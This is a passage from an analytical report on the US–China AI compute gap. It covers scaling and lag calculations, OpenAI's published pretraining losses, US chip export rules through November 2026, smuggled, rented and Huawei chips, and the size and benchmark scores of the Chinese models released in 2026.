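|---|---|---|
| Same techniques, a tenth of the compute | 10-fold | 11 months |
| The smaller lab's own techniques are 3 times as efficient | 3.3-fold | 6 months |
| Techniques reach the smaller lab a year late | 30-fold | 16 months |
| Technique gives the smaller lab 2-fold a year instead of 3-fold, after two years | 22.5-fold | 15 months |
| The smaller lab's compute grows 2-fold a year instead of 4-fold, after two years | 40-fold | 18 months |

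Each year that a technique takes to spread adds about five months. DeepSeek publishes its methods, while the leading American labs keep many of theirs secret, so the delay probably hurts Chinese labs more than American ones. The developer effects in the MIT regression suggest that companies keep some advantages to themselves, although a Chinese lab can have such advantages too.

In the last two cases, the lag keeps growing for as long as the growth rates differ. A lab with a permanent tenfold shortage of compute would stay a fixed amount of time behind, but export controls that slow the growth of its compute would leave it further behind every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a more extreme possibility, in which better algorithms help only if a lab has enough compute to use them. If compute limited both labs, progress would depend only on the fourfold annual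 growth in compute, and a tenfold shortage would mean a lag of ln 10 / ln 4 years, or about 20 months.

The calculation also bases performance only on effective training compute, but labs have had other ways to improve a model since late 2024.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The scaling laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The reinforcement learning that follows also takes compute, as do the long answers that reasoning models generate. A lab with a fixed number of chips can therefore improve its results by pretraining a better base model, doing more reinforcement learning, or letting the model reason for longer when it answers.

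Reinforcement learning used little compute at first. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, generated about 5.3 million answers during training. Even if each had reached the maximum of 65,536 tokens, generating them and training on them would have taken about 10^23 FLOP, or 3 per cent of V3's main run. This estimate assumes 8 operations per parameter per token and leaves out attention. A comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that by the time of Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American lab xAI, reinforcement learning was using nearly as much compute as pretraining. While its share was small, labs could multiply it quickly without many more chips. Once reinforcement learning and pretraining use about the same amount, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the lab's total compute, so the comment suggests that the boost may happen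 only once.

Reasoning models brought a large gain in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model, o3, had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. It attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made inference much more expensive.

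How much compute longer reasoning takes depends on how many people use the model. Pretraining a model like V3 with ten times the compute would take an extra 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while writing 5,000 more tokens per answer takes about 3.7 × 10^14. The lab would therefore have to serve about 80 billion answers before the longer reasoning used more arithmetic than the extra pretraining. The actual number is lower because chips sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory during text generation, and because the reinforcement learning also takes compute. Even so, longer reasoning takes less compute than the extra pretraining for a lab with few users, though it can take more for a lab with hundreds of millions.

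Reinforcement learning gives labs another reason to train smaller models for longer, because it involves so much inference. Patel and Han report that leading models now train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens for their size.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of recent progress came from outside pretraining. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of their base models on the same new text. He then fitted the reasoning models' scores on a general capability index to that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. The margin of error on that share runs from 35 to 75 per cent. The result may not apply to the closed American models,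 but it covers the kind of model that most Chinese labs release.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, when labs began using more reinforcement learning and more compute for inference. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, perhaps because labs had not trained their models for such conditions. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that the rate of improvement roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 but at Anthropic only in late 2025. This would fit each company getting a one-time boost when it adopted reinforcement learning at scale. If so, a lab that started late could quickly close some of the gap.

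### OpenAI's loss record

The largest American labs had long kept their pretraining losses, also known as log-perplexity, secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted labs to adopt the measure as a common basis for safety standards. The paper covers 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training.

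overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. The typical probability of the right token thus rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. The values are well below Chinchilla's 1.94 partly because code is easier to predict than ordinary text. OpenAI expects further large changes in ability between 0.70 and 0.68.

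Pretraining loss improved very unevenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must therefore have come from reinforcement learning and reasoning.

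By a rough comparison with the 2020 scaling law, OpenAI's slow progress before 2026 was more unusual than its faster progress since. The law's exponent of 0.050 implies that twelvefold annual growth in effective compute would lower a loss of 0.9 by about 0.1 a year. OpenAI's rate was about a fifth of that before 2026 and has been about one and a half times the predicted rate since then. The exponent comes from web text, however, and may well differ for code.

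That would support an explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of research and a stock of unused compute almost at once. The rapid fall would then be partly catching up and should slow. A more worrying possibility for rivals is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research.

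Some of the bend may come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures might not correct for OpenAI's vocabulary change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though this could not explain a bend in 2026. Newer models also train on more code, which should help them on a test made of code. But Ivanov found that switching between code and other text made little difference to his results for open-weight models, so the extra code is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

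The record does not show how much of the fall came from compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without training FLOP, token counts and model sizes, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI moved along an existing scaling law or found a better one.

### Loss as a yardstick

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it as a limit on AI development because it leaves out reinforcement learning, companies could manipulate it, and a limit would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement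 learning, which has safety problems of its own. Lorica's account of the post notes that companies could also use the time under a limit to find better ways to train. As an extreme example of manipulation, Ivanov describes a model that never produces the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but can be as capable as any other.

The objections also apply to the older view that compute, data and size largely determine how good a model is. That view still explains pretraining loss well, and the renewed fall in loss in 2026 shows that pretraining had not reached its limit. It explains what a model can do less well, since two models with the same loss can differ in ability as much as GPT-4o and o3. The number of tokens is a poor measure of the quality of the text, which Patel and Han found mattered more than six years of changes in model design. Size has become ambiguous too, with DeepSeek-V3's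 two parameter counts differing by a factor of eighteen.

Compute has kept more of its importance than data and model size have, because a lab needs it for every alternative. Reinforcement learning, longer answers and the experiments that lead to better techniques all run on the same chips as pretraining, as do the AI agents that now help with research. OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of tasks of two to four hours unaided in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October, according to company figures reported by the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). If agents come to do much of the work of finding better techniques, a lab with few chips will have fewer agents looking for the techniques it needs to make up for the shortage.

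## 2025 to November 2026: changing sales rules, rented chips and Chinese chips

How many chips Chinese labs can use depends partly on US export rules, which changed several times after January 2025. The United States announced a worldwide licensing system and dropped it, blocked sales of the H20 and allowed them again, and then allowed sales of the much faster H200. The Chinese government kept most of the H200s out of the mainland. Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, obtained smuggled ones and bought Huawei's. In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict the rentals.

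### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H20

Five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with easier terms for close allies. It also covered models for the first time. The law firm Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* that exporters would need a licence for the parameters of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 30 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's main training run. Models that anyone could download were exempt.

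Small orders were exempt too. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a buyer outside China could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year under this exception. That is about 1,700 H100s.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which industry and allied governments had protested against, and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period of uncertainty afterwards, because the rule had also written earlier BIS guidance into law and companies could not tell which parts still applied.

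In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, a slow chip with fast memory that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. The rule also covered any other chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. By then Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about supposed security risks in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it.

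### January 2026: the H200 case by case

The next change went much further because it applied to the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and far faster than the H20, and has more memory than either. On 15 January, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials began to judge applications to sell the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them.

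The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names, is just below the TPP limit, at about 20,900. Nvidia's B300 is far above it, at about 56,000.

An exporter has to meet several conditions before BIS will consider an application on this basis:

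- The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale there.
- The exports may not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' speed, memory and interconnect. It must have its headquarters there and no financial stake in the sale.
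- The buyer may not be a military user, and must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they have to pass through an American laboratory on the way. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries.

One condition applies if the buyer rents out its H200s. Neither the buyer nor its customers may then share model parameters trained on those chips with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese lab that rents H200s from releasing an open-weight model trained on them. It is hard to see how BIS would enforce this inside China.

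### How many H200s arrived

Very few H200s reached China in the first half of the year. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Deliveries stayed negligible even as the US licensed more buyers, so American approvals were not what held up the chips (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

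In August, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, adds that the United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. The Chinese government wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips. Chinese officials were issuing import licences case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

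Shipping H200s to Hong Kong satisfied both governments' rules, because American export law treats it as part of China, so a licence for China covers it, while China's customs service treats it as separate from the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Hong Kong cannot power them. An H200, with its share of the server and cooling, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 600,000 would need more than 0.8 gigawatts.

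The figure of 600,000 should be treated with caution. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, or 16 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, so the sales should eventually show up in its regional accounts. Nvidia does not expect the blockage to clear soon, and its forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

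By mid-November other large internet companies had also received around 10,000 H200s each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). If four to six companies received that many, the mainland had 40,000 to 60,000, plus smaller numbers from intermediaries. Only the 20,000 at ByteDance and Tencent are reasonably well documented. Prices suggest buyers wanted many more. In October a university agreed to pay 437,350 yuan (roughly $60,000) each for two H200 cards, and sellers were quoting about three times the previous year's price for an eight-chip server.

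Even 10,000 H200s are useful. At the utilisation that DeepSeek reached on its H800s, they would finish DeepSeek-V3's main training run in 11 days.

### What full sales would have added

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates the effect of selling China as many chips as the January rule allows. It puts the maximum at about 890,000, half of the slightly fewer than two million H200s and MI325Xs that IAPS thinks American customers bought in the previous year. The legal maximum could be higher, because the rule counts all American shipments since each product went on sale, and that total grows as Americans buy more. But the ban on delaying American orders could keep sales below the maximum.

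According to IAPS, 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026. That implies a starting level of at most about 356,000 H200 equivalents, which looks too low to include everything China owned. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 790,000 A800s and H800s sold before the 2023 ban and projects 1.9 million H20s and similar chips by the end of 2025. On arithmetic speed alone, these would equal between about 530,000 and 1.1 million H200s, depending on how many of the 790,000 were A800s, which are about a third as fast as H200s. IAPS may have meant only the processing power China would add in 2026. Measured against everything China owned, the increase would be much smaller than 250 per cent, though still large.

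IAPS also calculates what a single lab could do. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would match the American lab xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as it stood in March 2026, but this assumes that one lab would get almost a third of the national maximum. With 100,000, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI. If each user received 1,000 tokens a day, every chip would have to generate about 93 tokens per second. If each user received five reasoning answers a day, of 6,100 tokens each, every chip would have to generate about 2,800. The comparison with OpenAI is therefore more convincing for short chats than for reasoning models or agents.

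The think tank opposes the sales mainly because it doubts that anyone can enforce the conditions. It cites dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and argues that once a chip is in China, American exporters cannot check who uses it or for what. To address this, BIS requires customer screening and lists of remote users. BIS can check those documents before the sale, but afterwards the exporter has to rely on the buyer to abide by them.

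So far Beijing's import policy has limited Chinese labs more than the American cap has. The 40,000 to 60,000 chips that may have arrived are 4 to 7 per cent of the maximum IAPS calculated.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was barred from buying. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing time to a foreign customer was not an export, because no hardware, software or technology crossed a border. A data centre in Malaysia that had lawfully acquired Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them to a Chinese lab, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Renting gave labs access to newer chips than the H200, but they depended on foreign data centre operators and on the rules not changing.

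Rented chips are the hardest part of China's compute to measure. CSIS leaves foreign clouds out of its count, and trade statistics show where chips went but not who used them. A large data centre of 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 H100s or 50,000 newer GB200s. The GB200 has about 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed, so one such site could give its tenants the equivalent of 70,000 to 125,000 H100s, more than all the H200s known to have reached the mainland.

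The market's reaction to the November rule suggests that Chinese customers mattered a great deal to data centres in the region. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. None of this evidence gives a total, which could plausibly be anywhere from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand H100 equivalents.

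### Smuggled chips

The same analysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If they were all H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling, there would be about 1.1 million. If they were all GB200s, at about 2 kilowatts each, there would be 750,000, with the combined arithmetic speed of 1.9 million H100s. Both counts would be higher if the 1.5 gigawatts covered only the chips.

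SemiAnalysis keeps much of its evidence for paying subscribers, but it has published some trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of the difference arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so goods that pass through a third country appear only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which Chinese companies may buy freely.

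Prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is about the price of an eight-chip AI server and far more than that of an ordinary server. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now above the average for servers going to the United States. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade was worth $11 billion or more in 2026.

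At $400,000 for each eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips. These would need between 0.3 and 0.45 gigawatts, or 20 to 30 per cent of the 1.5 gigawatts. The published data therefore support the claim that restricted chips reached China in large numbers, but most of the total rests on earlier years, other routes and private sources. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest share was re-exported from the United States. These figures do not cover those re-exports, so their estimate could still be right. A cautious reader might treat 200,000 chips as fairly well supported and a million as possible.

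Smuggling on the scale of $11 billion is large for China but small for the world market, since it equals about a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2026.

### Huawei's chips and what limits them

Huawei, the telecommunications company, designs China's most important AI chips, the Ascend series. CSIS projected that Chinese companies would receive 1.9 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2024 and 2025. This count does not include chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, or those that Alibaba and Baidu design for themselves. The 910B has about a third of the H100's arithmetic speed, and the 910C, which joins two processors in one package, has about four-fifths.

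Kessler gave Congress a much lower estimate in June 2025, saying that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some of the difference may come from processors that Huawei already had. In its early 2025 report on DeepSeek and Huawei, CSIS cited officials who said TSMC had made more than two million 910B processors that ended up with Huawei despite the controls. Huawei could package these into finished chips faster than Chinese factories could make new processors. Once that stock runs out, Huawei's output will depend on Chinese manufacturing.

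Chinese factories have trouble making fast processors because they lack the best lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and their only supplier, the Dutch company ASML, cannot sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, uses older machines and prints each fine layer in several passes. It reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022, which CSIS describes as well beyond what experts had thought possible. But each extra pass takes more machine time and adds another chance of a defect. If 10 per cent of chips failed at each of three extra steps, only 73 per cent would survive all three. Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its failure rate, and CSIS expects China to keep such figures secret.

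The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory also limit production of Huawei's Ascend chips, because each processor needs several stacks of it. Making twice as many processors would not yield twice as many usable chips without enough memory for them. Huawei also needs to replace the American software that engineers use to design chips. CSIS expects this to be harder than replacing Google's Android phone software, because Huawei could start from open-source code when it replaced Android.

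Huawei is reportedly testing its own extreme-ultraviolet machine. According to CSIS, it aimed to make 5-nanometre chips in 2026 and to reach volume production in 2027. Success would remove the main limit on processors, but a prototype is a long way from a machine that runs reliably in a factory.

This helps explain why Beijing keeps most H200s out. The policy leaves Chinese labs with fewer chips now but guarantees customers for Huawei and its suppliers, who need the revenue and experience to improve.

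### The rule of November 2026

BIS had asked in 2023 how it might regulate remote access, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reports that the rule was already well advanced before it was published. A scandal probably determined the timing. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The rule appeared days later (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The rule stayed in place after Huang returned to Nvidia by early December.

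Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

The rule partly keeps BIS's old view of computing services and regulates the chips instead. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work as a single system. It also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving its chips.

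An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

The threshold equals about 210 of the faster B300s, or 5,070 H20s. With 760 H200s, a lab could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the background section in about 22 days, and repeat DeepSeek-V3's main run in about five months. The threshold therefore allows research and fairly large training runs, but nothing near the frontier. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was more than 2,000 times as large. The new threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer outside China receive each year.

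Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains "contestable" statements about whether earlier rentals were legal, which could put operators who relied on BIS's advice at legal risk. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

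Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that chips will be passed on to China. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips there without a licence if the seller files monthly reports, which favours American cloud companies over local ones. The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on some designers of advanced chips, which should make it harder to repeat Huawei's purchases from TSMC.

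The same document formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters. BIS kept a few parts, such as the worldwide reach of US law over foreign-made advanced chips. Like the Diffusion Rule, the resulting rules apply to third countries, but they are narrower because most of the world needs no licence as long as Chinese companies are not the main users.

The rule depends heavily on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. It also leaves a gap within the United States, where, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies may legally build data centres and use them from abroad.

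### Chinese and American totals

CSIS gives the most complete comparison, based on SemiAnalysis data. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. (CSIS also gives a total of 4.8 million for China, but the components it lists add up to 4.6 million.) The ratio is about three to one, but this counts an H20 as equal to an American lab's best chip. The table converts China's chips to H100 equivalents by arithmetic speed and also includes figures from the other sources.

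| Source of Chinese compute | Number | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800, sold before the 2023 ban | 790,000 | 250,000 to 790,000 |
| H20 and similar, to end of 2025 | 1.9 million | about 280,000 |
| Huawei 910B and 910C, 2024 and 2025 | 1.9 million | 610,000 to 1.5 million |
| Total in CSIS's count | 4.6 million | 1.1 to 2.6 million |
| Smuggled chips, to late 2026 | 1.5 gigawatts | 1.1 to 1.9 million |
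| H200s on the mainland, late 2026 | 20,000 to 60,000 | 20,000 to 60,000 |
| Rented abroad | unknown | perhaps tens to hundreds of thousands |

The ranges for A800s, H800s and Huawei chips come from not knowing how many of each model there were, but the real uncertainty is wider. The H20 figure assumed that deliveries would continue through 2025, although the American and Chinese governments both interrupted them. If Kessler was right about Huawei's output, the Huawei estimate is also much too high. However, the 890,000 H200s that IAPS considers possible would add about 35 to 80 per cent to CSIS's total.

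The American figure must also be converted, since it counts Nvidia's newest chips together with older ones and with Google's and Amazon's own designs. If the average chip in that figure was between half as fast as an H100 and equally fast, the United States had 7 to 14 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. That is about 3 to 12 times CSIS's total for China. Including the full estimate for smuggled chips lowers the range to about 1.6 to 6.5 times, though some of those chips arrived only in 2026. The best single estimate is probably about 5 times, but anything from 2 to 12 times is possible. Both countries' totals and the smuggling estimate come from SemiAnalysis, so an error in its methods could affect all of them.

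Published comparisons in FLOP/s can be more misleading. CSIS calculates that the main American labs would have 30 times as much computing power at the end of 2024 as China planned for its national computing network in 2025. It counts each H100 as 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the peak speed for 8-bit numbers when many of them are zeros. If China's target is in 16-bit operations, the ratio would be about seven at the 16-bit speed used in this report.

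The gap probably widened in 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter was $107.6 billion, the price of about two million chips at $50,000 each. American companies bought many of them, while most of China's H200s sat in Hong Kong. But Huawei's 2026 production is too uncertain for us to calculate a reliable new ratio.

CSIS argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough for one lab, and thinks China could build a cluster of 300,000 to 500,000 chips. That would be enough for a very large training run, but it would also take a large share of the chips that other Chinese labs and cloud companies need. China's entire counted stock at the end of 2025 was roughly comparable to OpenAI's alone.

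## 2026: what Chinese labs built and where they ran short

Three Chinese labs released large new models in 2026, built with these chips and others rented abroad. Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released GLM-5 in February, DeepSeek published its report on V4 in June, and Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July. K3 scored within a few points of the best American models on many tests. The shortage of compute was less visible in test scores than in paused subscriptions, limits on free use and, by November, delayed models.

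### Size and training compute

All these models use a mixture-of-experts design, and most are larger than DeepSeek-V3. The sizes and token counts in the table come from *GLM-5* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. The compute figures come from the 6ND rule, with N as the number of parameters that each token uses.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
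|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 |

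Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), and the model card give no token count, so the last row assumes the same number as for V4-Pro. At the speed DeepSeek reached on its H800s, 10,000 chips would need about 70 days for a training run of this size. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done it in less than nine hours.

V4-Pro took about three times the compute of V3, whose report came out a year and a half earlier. That is roughly a doubling every year, half the growth rate assumed earlier for the leading American lab.

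### Cheaper attention and smaller parameters

Reasoning models and agents work with very long texts, which take a lot of computation to process with ordinary attention. The model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text's length quadruples the computation. All three labs redesigned the attention mechanism.

Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a small extra module scores the earlier tokens and attention is computed only over the most relevant ones. Z.ai reports that about 90 per cent of the comparisons in long texts are redundant, and that skipping them cuts the arithmetic of attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2. It first trained GLM-5 with full attention, then converted it to sparse attention by training on about 23 billion more tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

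DeepSeek went further in V4, which mostly alternates between two kinds of layer. In one, the model merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one, and V4-Pro uses only the 1,024 most relevant merged entries. In the other, the model merges the entries of every 128 tokens and uses all the merged entries, about 8,000 for a text of a million tokens. Both kinds of layer also keep the entries for the latest 128 tokens unmerged. DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. DeepSeek also stores most of the experts' parameters in 4 bits instead of 8, so V4-Pro takes up only about a fifth more memory than V3, although it has 2.4 times as many parameters.

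In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size however long the text is. Only the other 24 need a cache that grows with the text. The router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. Moonshot calculates the corrections that keep the experts equally busy directly from the router's scores, whereas DeepSeek adjusted them by a small fixed amount after every training step. Moonshot estimates that all its changes together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2, its previous model, so it could match K2's performance with about 40 per cent of the compute.

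Moonshot used this gain to train a larger model rather than a cheaper one. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that developers of open models had focused on reinforcement learning and inference while their base models stayed at around a trillion parameters, which would widen the gap to the best closed models. K3 uses more than twice as many parameters per token as V4-Pro. DeepSeek put more of its effort into lowering the cost of producing long answers.

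### Which chips the labs used

The labs have disclosed more about which chips can run their models than about which chips trained them. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's. It also cut the number of attention heads by a third because it considered the number in DeepSeek's V3, chosen to suit the H800, wrong for other hardware. DeepSeek tested V4's software for passing data between experts on both Nvidia and Ascend chips but published only the Nvidia version. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training of the V4 models on an Ascend cluster. These accounts are good evidence that Chinese chips can run and post-train such models, but they do not establish that anyone pretrained one of them on Chinese chips.

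DeepSeek made V4 easier to run on hardware with slow links. It calculates that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second a chip performs, because the data can then move while the chip computes, without slowing it down. At its 8-bit peak of about 296 trillion operations per second, an H20 would need links of only 48 gigabytes per second, while an H800 would need about 320. The lower requirement for slower processors also helps Huawei.

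InfoQ (2025) reported that Moonshot trained K2 on H800s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on insiders, that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3. If so, K3, the Chinese model with the best scores in July, depended on the overseas chip rentals that the United States moved to restrict in November.

### The gap in scores and in months

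Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, two firms that test models independently, scored K3 soon after its launch. The table gives their results as quoted by Moonshot and in codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's strongest model in the comparison, and GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
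| Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 57.1 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 51.1 |
| GDPval-AA (office work, Elo) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1510 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work by agents, Elo) | 1548 | 1583 | 1495 | 1260 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.2 | 56.1 | 50.5 |
| Legal Research Bench | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 31.3 |

Elo ratings come from comparing answers in pairs. Fable 5's 61-point lead on GDPval-AA means that judges should prefer its answer about 59 per cent of the time. K3 was therefore close to the American models, and beat one of them on two tests, but GLM-5.2 was well behind.

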